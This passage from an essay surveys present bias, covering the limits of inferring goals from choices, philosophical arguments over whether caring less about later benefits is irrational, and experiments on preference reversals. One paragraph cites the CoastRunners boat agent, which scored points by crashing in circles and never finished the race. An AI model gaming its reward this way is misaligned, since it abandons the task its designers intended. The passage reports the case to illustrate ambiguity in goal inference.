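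Observing the value of waiting helps. A researcher could ask an agent each day what she would pay to have someone else file her tax return at once. A patient agent delays only if a much better day may come, so her payoffs must vary a lot, and her value of waiting drops quickly as the deadline approaches. The value falls more slowly for an agent who delays because of present bias. Heidhues and Strack applied this to the same consistent agent, assuming that she was sophisticated and that the observer knew δ to be 1. With five days of data, any β from 0.82 to 1.28 was still possible. With twenty days, the possible range was narrow. But if the observer did not know δ, even twenty days of data could not rule out a β of 0.84.

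Heidhues and Strack stress that their result applies only to this kind of data. Within the β model, someone who pays to have options removed reveals that her preferences are inconsistent. They also describe a sophisticated agent who would welcome a tax on completing a pleasant task, because it would stop her from settling for a poor payoff on the second day. Someone who expected to choose consistently would never want her payoffs reduced. They do not conclude that present bias is rare. It may cause much last-minute behaviour, but researchers cannot establish this from the dates alone.

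### Planners and goals

Heidhues and Strack assume that the agent follows the β formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow her to be irrational in any way. They describe an agent as a goal and a planner. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. The planner is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the agent's biases and blind spots. They suppose that an observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation and wants to work out which goal and planner produced that behaviour.

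At least four pairs fit everything the saver does.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| A comfortable old age and some pleasures now | Mostly sensible, but gives too much weight to today |
| A reward of 1 for whatever she actually does, and 0 for anything else | Perfect: always takes the action with the highest reward |
| A reward of −1 for whatever she actually does, and 0 for anything else | Perverse: always takes the action with the lowest reward |
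| Empty: every action is worth 0 | Produces her behaviour whatever the goal is |

Her friends would choose the first pair, but her behaviour is no evidence against the other three. Any goal fits her behaviour if combined with a suitable planner.

Preferring the simplest pair, in line with Occam's razor, would not rule out the last three pairs in the table, because they are among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the goal generates the agent's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three pairs consist of little more than a description of that behaviour.

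Simplicity can't even settle whether the saver wants comfort or misery. Someone could reverse both the goal and the way of choosing that her friends attribute to her, so that she wants a miserable old age and mostly chooses the worst means to it. This account predicts the same choices, and the program for it is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the friends' pair is probably more complex than the others, because it must specify how far she falls short of her goals in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include such details. Views of what is rational also differ across cultures, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and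 Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a proof. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the friends' pair had the shortest description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

A critic may object that this problem is not special to goals. Physicists explain events by laws together with starting conditions, and someone could construct a "law" that produces the whole history of the universe from no starting conditions. If simplicity cannot exclude that law, physics has the same problem. A defender can accept this and reply that it matters less in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers general relativity and a rival theory that makes the same predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but either theory can be used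 to make those predictions. With goals, the choice matters because it affects how to help. Someone who wanted to help the saver would move money into her pension if her friends' pair were correct, but would leave her alone if her goal were to do whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer who knows nothing about her planner cannot rule out falling short of her goals by at least half the largest possible amount.

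Even an observer who knows how an agent plans and discounts cannot be fully certain of her goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a change to the rewards that never shows in behaviour. Suppose the agent gets a bonus whenever she enters a situation and loses an amount of equal value to her when she leaves it. The bonuses and losses cancel out, so she makes the same choices as before, and no amount of data on those choices can reveal whether the bonuses exist.

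The discount factor is harder to recover. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers often assume they know it. Some have shown that data can identify it if people's beliefs are correct and their rewards meet certain restrictions, or if the researcher can observe experts who plan over different lengths of time. The problem is worse for agents who do not discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that these agents' behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their goals to determine which course of action would be best for them.

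Assumptions about beliefs can also determine the conclusion in advance. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) examines how far choices determine β, δ and a person's utilities, assuming that people's expectations match what tends to happen. If a saver wrongly distrusts a sound pension fund, an analyst who relies on this assumption could mistake her distrust for a preference for the present.

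The same ambiguity applies to artificial agents, because Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume in their proofs that the agent is human. They mention a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which scored highly by crashing around in circles and never finished the race. Someone who saw only the boat's movements might conclude that the program's goal was to win and that it was bad at racing. Its designers knew from setting up the training that they had rewarded it for points, which it was good at getting.

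### Assumptions that restore an answer

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would make it possible to infer the rest.

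Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Make a minimal assumption about what someone wants, such as that she prefers more money to less, so that her bets reveal what she believes.
2. Compare those beliefs with the true probabilities.
3. If they differ, look for a general theory of her preferences and mistakes that explains her behaviour here and in as many other settings as possible.

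The gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that tails is due after a run of heads, illustrates the method. After seeing a fair coin land heads six times, a gambler can bet on either side. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she has a 45 per cent chance of winning a dollar. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she has a 55 per cent chance. She bets on tails. If she wants the dollar equally in both cases, she must think that tails is more than 55 per cent likely. After six tails she makes the opposite bet, and if she has seen no flips she treats the two sides as equally likely.

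Once an observer knows about this mistake, he can use her other choices to learn what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she asks for the reverse. In each case she attaches blueberries to the side she thinks more likely, so she must like them better. If the observer had assumed she made no mistakes, he could not have learned from these choices which berry she prefers.

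The first step relies on an assumption that her choices cannot confirm, though few people would dispute it for a coin toss. The assumption is less safe when the person already has a stake in the outcome. For example, a researcher might let the saver bet on whether her pension fund will pay its pensioners next year, to find out whether distrust explains her spending. But if the fund failed, she would be poorer and might need the winnings more, so her bet would reflect that need as well as her beliefs.

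The method can also show that someone made a mistake without showing what caused it. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetics and predicts that she will, but asks for them during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may still have had her original goal but given in to the immediate pain, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Her false prediction fits both explanations equally well.

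Another approach is to list the kinds of agent that might have produced the behaviour and calculate how probable each one is. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers someone's tastes, beliefs and discounting together. The possible agents include those who do not discount, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and those with false beliefs, and any of them may choose somewhat at random.

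In their main example, someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. An identical shop was closer to where she started, so her route was a poor one whether she preferred doughnuts or vegetables. The program infers that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. A sophisticated agent with the same tastes would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

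Evans and colleagues also gave the program three episodes in which the same agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to the café. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent. A version that did not allow for inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 per cent thought that she preferred the café. With so few people, that is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree. The result also compares the program with human judgement, not with the agent's true preference.

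The program reaches an answer because its list leaves out most of the planners that Armstrong and Mindermann allow, such as agents that systematically seek what they like least. The answer also depends on how probable each kind of agent is at the start. When Evans and colleagues made very erratic agents less likely, the figure rose above 59 per cent. Observers' explanations also depend on what they know about the agent. When people knew that she was familiar with the area and had chosen the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. Without this background, people more often suggested that she preferred one of the doughnut shops or was mistaken about something, such as whether the nearer shop was open.

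Some decisions can reveal more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where a preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. A doctor, for example, might treat a healthy patient or send a sick one home. Greater uncertainty makes the trade-off easier to identify, and an observer can sometimes identify it exactly even if the person does not decide optimally. But these are separate decisions, not plans carried out over time, so the result does not show how to recover a discount function.

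### Whether there is a fact to find

A person may have a goal even if her choices cannot reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who holds a very strong hand and must decide whether to match her opponent's bet or fold. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but he has been betting confidently. She matches the bet, perhaps because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the one better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same act.

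If the player were a computer program, someone who knew what its variables stood for could read its code and see whether it calculated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, and whether it matched the bet when its chances were good or when they were poor. Neither could be determined from the single act. With a human player, it is hard to work out what the activity in her brain represents. An observer could also watch her play a hand when she already knew her opponent's cards, but he would again need assumptions about how people pursue their goals to interpret what she did.

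Kőszegi and Rabin also treat beliefs and utility as real mental states and experiences, which choices reveal only in part. They accept further evidence from what people say, how they smile and their brain activity. On this view, there is a fact about whether the saver expects to save next month and whether she would hate to sign her employer's form. A researcher could ask her about both, though her answers might be mistaken or dishonest.

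Evidence may not be able to answer other questions. Suppose someone chooses candy over an apple. Kőszegi and Rabin think that a researcher could measure how happy she is and compare that with how happy she would be if only apples were available. But they doubt that any data could show whether she would have been happier choosing the apple when candy was also available, because she did not choose the apple. They add that this makes it philosophically difficult to say what it means to call her choice a mistake.

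The same difficulty applies to the saver's β. Suppose an observer knew everything she believed and felt on payday, and so knew that she gave tonight's dinner more weight than an equal pleasure next month. He could still ask whether the extra weight was part of what she valued or a distortion of it. To call it a distortion, he would need a reason to think she ought to give the two pleasures equal weight.

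## Whether caring less about later benefits is itself irrational

Many philosophers think there is a reason not to care less about benefits just because they come later. If they are right, the saver may have exactly the goals we would infer from her spending and serve them perfectly, yet be irrational for having them. Both explanations of her behaviour could then be true, because her goals would have a different structure and that structure would itself be irrational.

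Having an irrational goal is different from pursuing a goal badly. A woman who wants to reach the station and takes the wrong bus fails by her own standard. Criticising her for wanting to go to the station requires a standard that she may not share. David Hume denied that reason supplies one, writing in 1739 that a person could prefer "even my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater" without going against reason. His followers, the Humeans, can still criticise her for taking the wrong bus, or for wanting to go to the station because of a false belief about what is there. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, a guide to the philosophical debate, says they can also object to preferences that conflict, such as preferring apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. Humeans reject any further demand that a person have good reasons for her most basic desires.

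Near bias covers only cases in which distance in time itself makes a person care less. Someone who prefers dinner tonight to a voucher for next year because the restaurant may have closed by then is not near-biased. Neither is the driver who misjudged the pothole. To isolate the attitude, Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagined a man called Proximus who knows all the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't wish he were different. Proximus often chooses a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one soon, and gives up a much greater pleasure later for a small one soon.

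### Whether distance in time is arbitrary

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests that near pleasures seem greater than they are, as near objects look larger. Proximus makes no such mistake, so his critics have to find fault with the preference itself. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that coming earlier or later is "not a reasonable ground" for caring more about one moment's experience than about another's. Sullivan defended a similar view in her book *Time Biases* (2018). As Campbell (2019) explains in a review of the book, she holds that a rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences, and that a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. She thinks the same principle explains why it is irrational to value a mug more just because one already owns it. If a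 pleasure's distance from the present is also arbitrary, near bias is irrational.

Parfit's best-known example, a man who is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, makes the principle attractive. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day. Podgorski uses a simpler case, in which Garfield minds pain on Mondays more than pain on other days, whether the Monday is past or future. He would rather have an operation on Tuesday without anaesthetic than on Monday with it. Most people think that both are irrational, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week is no reason to care more or less about a pain.

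The principle allows for ordinary tastes. Someone can prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla just because she enjoys it more, since a difference in enjoyment is not arbitrary. But Garfield's pain feels the same on Monday as on Tuesday, so he can't defend a preference between the days in the same way.

Podgorski nevertheless finds the argument hard to defend even against Garfield. A Humean will say that no one needs a reason for a basic preference. A less radical philosopher may accept that there are reasons for some preferences but think a preference is permissible when there is no reason for or against it. Others think that people's desires give them reasons. If getting what he wants is good for Garfield, having the pain on Tuesday is in one way better for him, and he has a reason to prefer it. The argument works only if all these views are false. Someone who is certain that Garfield is irrational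 can conclude that they are, as Parfit did, while someone who finds one of them convincing can decide that Garfield is odd but not irrational.

If the argument works at all, it applies to every kind of near bias. The saver with a β of 0.7 treats this month differently from all later ones, much as the man in Parfit's example treats Tuesdays differently from other days. A constant discounter singles out no period, but she also gives a pleasure less weight because of its date. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who wants a cookie now because it comes sooner, but who no longer cares about getting one a day sooner when she already has to wait a week. A strict defender of neutrality thinks she goes wrong in the first choice, before her preferences can conflict.

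### Who feels a pain and when

Parfit thought that the best objection to Proximus was that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. But he noticed that many of Proximus's critics cannot use it, because they think a rational person may care more about her own pains than about a stranger's, although a stranger's are no less painful. Proximus can reply that if a rational person may consider *who* will feel a pain, she may also consider *when*. His critics can point out that a later pain will still be his, while a stranger's never will be. Parfit replied that this shows only that time and personal identity are different things, not that one matters and the other doesn't.

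People also prefer pains to be over and pleasures to be still to come, and few would give up this preference, which is called future bias. Parfit imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. He hopes he had the ten hours, and he expects most people would hope for the same. If timing alone can never be a reason to care more or less about a pain or pleasure, his hope is as irrational as Proximus's choices.

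According to *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, most philosophers until recently condemned near bias and accepted future bias. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, call this combination untenable and reject both biases. Żuradzki, in *Time-biases and Rationality*, finds it very difficult to say what is irrational about near bias but thinks that future bias violates a basic requirement of rationality. Yu (2025), in *Time Biases and Rationality*, partly defends both.

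Rejecting both biases is consistent, but it means telling the patient that he should hope his operation is still to come. Sullivan accepts this kind of conclusion. She thinks evolution gave people stronger feelings about events they could control, which were mostly in the near future. This would explain why people are much less future-biased about others. Parfit says he would be deeply distressed to learn that his mother had suffered for months before she died, although he is indifferent to his own past pain. If the bias disappears when people think about someone they love, it may be a product of evolution that they have no good reason to keep. But evolution also gave people their aversion to pain, so an evolutionary origin alone doesn't make a preference irrational.

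The present is even harder to treat as just another date. Parfit asks how it could be irrational to mind agony more while one is in it. A strict defender of neutrality can answer that minding it more is fine, but that a person should not end her present agony if that means greater agony later. Podgorski thinks special concern for present experience is easier to defend than near bias, because on several theories of time only present experiences are real or felt. This argument does not support the saver with a β of 0.7, even though she gives extra weight only to the present, because her "present" lasts a month, and on the first of the month a dinner on the twentieth is no more real than one in her old age.

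### Whether she must prefer what is best for her

Another argument starts from self-interest. Sullivan holds that a rational person always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. Proximus knowingly chooses a life that will go worse, so he is irrational. This argument also applies to constant discounting, because it relies only on a single choice of a lesser pleasure over a greater one.

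Podgorski objects that rational people care about things other than their own good, such as other people or making beautiful art. If they may sometimes put these ahead of their own welfare, a critic has to explain why Garfield may not also care about Mondays. The critic could say that caring about Mondays is arbitrary, but would then be relying on the first argument. It also does not help to accuse Garfield only of "prudential" irrationality, meaning that he fails to do what his self-interest requires. Podgorski points out that one could also define a "Monday-prudential" rationality that requires special concern for Mondays, which Garfield would satisfy perfectly. The critic still has to show that only the prudential standard has any authority.

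Some philosophers appeal to compensation. It is usually unfair to make one person suffer for another's benefit, but a saver who goes without now will get the benefit herself. David Brink concludes that her sacrifice is rational because compensation is automatic. Dorsey believes in neutrality too and would like the argument to succeed, but in *Should We Delay Gratification?* he says he thinks it assumes its conclusion. Whether 100 units of comfort at seventy compensate the saver for losing 80 units of pleasure today depends on how much weight she should give the later units. If they count for only 70, as they do for someone with a β of 0.7, they don't fully compensate her.

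Parfit adds that an attitude can be bad for someone without being irrational. Grief makes a widow unhappy, and she may have good reason to try to recover from it, but she can still have reason to grieve. Similarly, near bias might greatly harm the saver, and give her a reason to seek treatment if one existed, without being irrational.

### Regret

At seventy, the saver may regret spending her pay, and she could have predicted this. It seems foolish to do something one knows one will regret.

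The argument seems to apply to a constant discounter too, but that depends on how she weighs the past. Take the saver who reduces a benefit's weight by a tenth for each year of delay and spends now because 100 units of comfort in thirty years count as about 4. If she applies the same rule to the past, a pleasure gains weight with each year that passes. At seventy, she will count a dinner from thirty years ago about 24 times as much as an equal pleasure today, and she will still be glad she spent the money. Few people value old dinners so highly. If she gives them no more weight than present pleasures, she will wish she had saved.

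Her regret is weak evidence of a mistake, however, because someone who cares little about the past will regret good choices too. Campbell describes an example from Sullivan's book in which a person can have 10 units of pleasure now or 1 unit later. If she gives past pleasures no weight, she will regret choosing the 10 as soon as she has enjoyed them, because the 1 would still be to come. She would never regret choosing the 1. Sullivan relies on the principle that a well-informed person may prefer an option she knows she will never regret to one she knows she will, and concludes that it is absurd to give past pleasures no weight.

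Podgorski doubts that principle. He thinks that if regret matters, so does regret at the moment of choosing, which a person who takes 1 unit instead of 10 will feel. A near-biased saver who puts her pay into a pension is in a similar position, since on payday she would rather have spent it. Whether she saves or spends the money, she will at some time prefer to have done otherwise.

Podgorski also borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. A diner can take a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eat the sorbet. Or she can take a pill that makes her hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less, and then eat the ice cream. With the first pill, she will regret not having the ice cream. With the second, she will be glad she avoided the sorbet. A person who always avoided regret would therefore choose to eat something she hates.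 Podgorski suggests counting only the regrets that a person is committed to endorsing now. This would let the diner ignore the effects of the second pill, but it also means that a critic cannot simply cite the saver's unhappiness at seventy. The critic has to show that the saver's outlook today already commits her to taking that unhappiness seriously.

### Exploiting someone whose ranking reverses

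The arguments so far appeal to a standard that a Humean may reject, but another argument tries to show that some near-biased people lose by their own standards. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 is due to receive $100 in 30 days, and each dollar gives her one unit of enjoyment on the day she gets it. A trader offers to replace the $100 with $110 in 31 days for a $1 fee. She values the two sums at 70 and 77, so she pays. On the thirtieth day, he offers her $100 at once in place of the next day's $110, again for $1. She now values the sums at 100 and 77, so she pays again. She ends up with the $100 she was originally due, minus $2 in fees. On both days, she would rank refusing both offers above accepting both.

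Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if the woman does not foresee the second trade, since otherwise she would have no reason to pay for the first. Her ranking must also reverse over time, which never happens with a constant discounter. The argument therefore applies to a woman who gives every later date a weight of 0.7, but not to one who discounts by a tenth per day, even though the latter gives next year practically no weight. Being exploitable in this way is therefore a separate problem from neglecting the distant future.

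Some philosophers use the exploitation argument against near bias in general anyway. People's actual discounting is closer to a hyperbola than to a constant rate. If only constant discounting is safe from exploitation, then the near bias of nearly everyone is little evidence that near bias is reasonable.

Podgorski finds a gap in the argument. Suppose that on Monday a woman values Tuesday's pleasures at half of Monday's, and Wednesday's at two-thirds of Tuesday's. She would give up 6 units on Tuesday for 10 on Wednesday, because she counts those 10 as about 6.7 on Tuesday. If on Tuesday she again discounts the next day by half, the 10 units are worth only 5 to her, and she pays to reverse the exchange. But if she has become more patient and discounts Wednesday by only a third, she keeps the exchange. Her preferences on Monday are the same in both cases, so how she discounts on a single day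 doesn't show that a trader can exploit her. The argument also has to assume that she discounts a given delay in the same way every day, which Podgorski calls Stationarity.

People's preferences change in many ways that don't seem irrational, which is a reason to doubt that rationality requires Stationarity. A young woman may care most about her career and later care most about her children, and a clever trader could profit from that change too. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality makes any demands across time, because a person can act only on the outlook she has at the moment. He and Isaac Levi also argue that being exploitable is a sign of irrationality only if the person controls all the choices involved at once. The woman with the $100 never controls both trades at once. If she could settle them both on the first day, she would accept the first and refuse the second.

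Pettigrew also objects that a woman who got rid of her β would escape the trader but would then choose $110 tomorrow over $100 today, which is a loss by her present standards. By those standards, no other set of preferences would serve her at least as well in every situation.

Podgorski thinks the best version of the argument doesn't depend on what the discounter does later. On this version, someone who discounts in a certain way is committed to endorsing the same way of discounting when later dates arrive. If that pattern would make her exploitable, she is already endorsing something self-defeating. But it is hard to say what "endorsing" means. It can't mean believing that the pattern is rational, since she might have good evidence for a false belief about rationality. It also can't mean wanting to keep the pattern. A woman with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 cares equally about all later dates,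 so today she would like to be free of her bias next month, yet on this version she ought to endorse it.

### A later self who is almost someone else

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also suggested a defence of something close to near bias. Memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits connect a person to her later self, and these connections usually weaken over the years. If they are what makes it rational to care specially about one's own future, then it is rational to care less about a later self to whom one is less connected. A saver of thirty might reasonably care less about herself at seventy than about herself at thirty-one.

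Jeff McMahan supports this with a thought experiment. A woman of twenty has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years and a better life overall, but it would erase all her memories and radically change her character. McMahan thinks most people would doubt whether taking it is rational. Podgorski suspects most people would take it, and he explains any refusals differently. The treatment would end her involvement with her current projects and the people she loves, which gives her a reason to refuse even if her later pleasures count in full.

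Podgorski tests the idea with a case in which Jekyll needs an operation and must also take a pill that will suspend his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will hurt for one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and for two if he has it under the pill's influence. Someone who discounts for weak connections strongly enough to refuse McMahan's treatment should choose the two hours, but Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one. Sullivan argues similarly that a stressed, outgoing lawyer who will become quiet and calm on a meditation retreat still has as much reason to care what happens to him there. Campbell replies that the lawyer may have had a quiet side all along, so the case may not involve a weaker connection. If the retreat really changed his personality, Campbell finds it less obvious that he must care as much. Campbell's first reply does not work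 for Jekyll, because the pill will suspend his memories.

Even if the defence works, it does not fit the saver's case well. Psychological connections do not weaken steadily over time. A student about to go through a brief phase of extreme politics may have more in common with herself in ten years than with herself next spring. The β formula reduces the weight of a pleasure by 30 per cent within a month, although the saver will have almost the same memories and character next month as she has now. Weaker connections could give her a reason to care less about her life at seventy, but not to put off the first payment until next payday.

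The defence also conflicts with discounting at a constant rate. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who rejects discounting for weaker connections, argues that connections which fade at different speeds will not produce a single steady rate. Podgorski thinks this is clear without mathematics, since an illness such as Alzheimer's can speed up the loss. A person who discounts for weaker connections may therefore reverse her ranking of two options as time passes, which could leave her open to exploitation.

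### Favouring one's present standpoint

Dorsey defends near bias by analogy with love. Most people think a father may save his own child from a small harm even if he could save a stranger from a larger one instead. His relationship with the child justifies giving the child's interests more weight. Dorsey suggests that people may have closer bonds with their near future selves than with their distant ones, for example because they will still be committed to the same projects. If so, it is permissible for them to favour those nearer selves. The analogy doesn't imply that anyone must be near-biased, and a person without such bonds may remain neutral.

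Podgorski finds that few of the usual reasons for favouring family and friends apply to favouring one's nearer future selves. A daughter may owe her parents gratitude for raising her, but the saver's self next month has done nothing for her yet. Friends have shared experiences, but the saver has shared the same experiences with her self at seventy as with her self next month. Dorsey could say that simply caring more about someone is a reason to favour them, but then anyone who happened to favour people with green eyes would be justified. If "caring" means something deeper, such as love, near bias does not show that the saver feels it for herself next month.

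A more modest view is that a person may give priority to the goals she has now over goals she will only acquire later. Podgorski calls this Present-Aim Privilege. If someone expects to develop a passion for underwater hockey at fifty, she need not start saving for equipment she now finds pointless. This seems reasonable, but it does little to justify the saver in spending more now. Being comfortable at seventy is already one of her goals, and people hardly ever stop caring whether their lives are pleasant. The view would let her spend her pay on a novel she is writing now and will one day abandon, but it gives her no reason to prefer a restaurant meal this month to a greater pleasure later.

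The strongest defence of caring less about later benefits is therefore Hume's view that nobody needs a reason for what she ultimately wants. But it also implies that Garfield and the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays are not irrational, which many people will think is reason enough to reject it. Common opinion supports neutrality less than its defenders have claimed. Sidgwick thought that equal concern for all parts of one's life was central to the ordinary idea of pursuing pleasure rationally. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, thinks Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong, since most people have firm preferences that conflict with equal concern.

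### Which saver is irrational

Suppose first that the saver is like Proximus. She knows what her old age will be like, discounts it at a steady rate and spends her pay without false hopes. She serves her own goals, and no trader can exploit her. She is irrational only if people need good reasons for their basic preferences and the timing of a pleasure is not a good reason to prefer it. Her fault would then lie in what she values, so teaching her more about pensions or helping her keep her resolutions would not correct it.

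Suppose a saver says every month that she will start next month. Before each payday she prefers to save, but when it arrives she prefers to spend, so her choices can leave her worse off by the standards she has on every one of those days. Whether this makes her irrational depends on whether a person's preferences at different times have to be consistent. A Humean can accept that they do, because requiring consistency does not tell her what to want. A Humean who thinks that each month's preferences stand alone can criticise her only for mistakes within a month, such as still believing, after repeated failures, that she will save in the next one.

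## Whether agents change their minds, foresee it and bind themselves

On the usual description, the saver plans to save next month, changes her mind when the month arrives, and doesn't see the change coming. Experimenters can test each part of this by asking people in advance what they want for a later date and what they expect to choose, then asking again on the day. They can also offer people ways to bind themselves to a choice and see who accepts.

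### Whether rankings change as the date approaches

In many experiments on preference reversals, participants answer all the questions in one sitting, so the results cannot show whether people change their minds when the later date arrives.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, followed the same people over several weeks. They were first-year economics students in Vancouver who had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment was no extra trouble. Each student chose repeatedly between $100 and some amount from $99 to $110 a week later. From these choices Halevy worked out the smallest later payment each student would accept instead of the $100, in three situations:

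- choosing in week 0 between money in week 0 and money in week 1
- choosing in week 0 between money in week 4 and money in week 5
- choosing in week 4 between money in week 4 and money in week 5

A student has changed her mind only if her third answer differs from her second, because only those two concern the same payments. The usual test instead compares the first answer with the second, both given in one sitting. A researcher who infers a change of mind from that comparison assumes that people are equally impatient on different days, so that the third answer would match the first.

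In the main experiment, 117 students answered all three questions. A coin toss decided whether their earlier or later choice between weeks 4 and 5 would count. Some students might have repeated their earlier choice to hedge against the toss, so Halevy ran a second version, with a gap of five weeks, in which only the later choice counted. The 59 students in that version did not know they would choose again.

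| Answers | Main experiment | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 35% | 37% |
| First differs, other two the same | 13% | 5% |
| Second differs, other two the same | 10% | 10% |
| Third differs, other two the same | 21% | 20% |
| All three different | 21% | 27% |

Students in the first two rows kept to their plans. They made up 48 per cent of the main group and 42 per cent of the second, or 60 and 56 per cent if a difference of a dollar is ignored.

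Only the third row fits the β formula, under which a person is equally impatient every day but treats distant dates differently. In the main experiment, 9 of the 12 students in that row were *less* patient about the distant dates, so a β below 1 fits the exact answers of only 3 students out of 117. This count is probably too strict, since some students in the last row may have had such a β but answered erratically.

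The single-sitting test poorly predicted which students would change their minds. It would have classed 22 students in the main experiment as present-biased because they asked for less compensation for waiting when both payments were distant, but 8 of them later chose exactly as they had planned. Of the 37 students who became less patient when week 4 arrived, 18 had shown no sign of present bias in week 0. Another 24 students became more patient, and the difference between 37 and 24 could be due to chance.

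Halevy suggests two reasons why answers might vary without any present bias. A student who distrusts the experimenter may want money now but be willing to wait once it is clear that the later payment is really on offer, which fits the 8 students who kept to their plans. Others may have been short of cash on one of the days. In the main experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one of the two weeks, but only 4 of them did so in both. A lasting preference for the present should have shown up in both weeks. Even among the other students, though, nearly half changed their answers.

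Unpleasant work is a better test than money, because people need not spend money on the day they get it. In *Working Over Time* (2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger studied both in the same people. They recruited 102 participants in Berkeley for seven weeks and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The tasks were copying rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute.

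In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, and in week 2 they divided them again. Putting off one task could mean doing anything from half a task to one and a half tasks a week later. Everyone who completed the study got the same $100 at the end, so neither distrust of the payment nor impatience for it gave them a reason to do the work later. Participants also had to do at least ten tasks of each kind every week, so they knew what the work was like and had to log in on every date, however they divided the rest.

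In the laboratory study whose estimates of β for work and money Ericson and Laibson report, participants had planned about 9 per cent more work for the earlier date than they were willing to do when it came. Their choices about money changed much less. When dividing $20 between two dates three weeks apart, they put 47 cents more on the earlier date once it had arrived than they had in advance, and this difference could be due to chance.

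Halevy doubts that the contrast between work and money is real. Participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, so their surroundings changed as well as the date. He also points out that the procedure gave the earlier and later decisions different chances of being carried out, and that people's answers in such experiments are sensitive to risk.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, avoided the change of surroundings by running their whole study online over three consecutive days. Participants chose how much typing to do on each day at various rates of pay, and received all their money on the third day. They chose 14 per cent more typing for a later day than for the same day, and the estimates of β for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. For money, 41 people leaned towards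 the present and 39 the other way. The sample was small. Of the 138 people recruited, 80 remained after some dropped out and the researchers excluded those whose answers never varied or were the most erratic.

Imai and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they statistically combined the results of many experiments in which people divide money or work between dates. According to Cerrone and colleagues, this meta-analysis found that studies using money often report no statistically significant present bias on average, while studies using work tend to report a significant one.

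People can also change their plans without being short-sighted, because they have learned something new. Someone who planned 30 tasks for Monday may do fewer because she slept badly. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), whom Cerrone and colleagues cite, show that different assumptions about what people learned between planning and acting can explain the same choices if an observer sees only which option they ranked higher at each time. They add that an observer can learn more if people state how much money they would trade for a change in their work.

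Steep but constant discounting predicts that people will do the work they planned, so it cannot explain the missing tasks. Neither can distrust, because the payment did not depend on when people worked. A desire out of proportion to a person's judgement would leave planned tasks undone, as would a conflict between successive selves or a temptation that arises only on the day. Noisy foresight would too, if people expected next week's typing to be less unpleasant than it was, but that seems less likely here because they had just done some of it.

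### Whether people foresee the change

To find out whether people foresee such changes, Kőszegi and Rabin propose letting them bet on their own choices.

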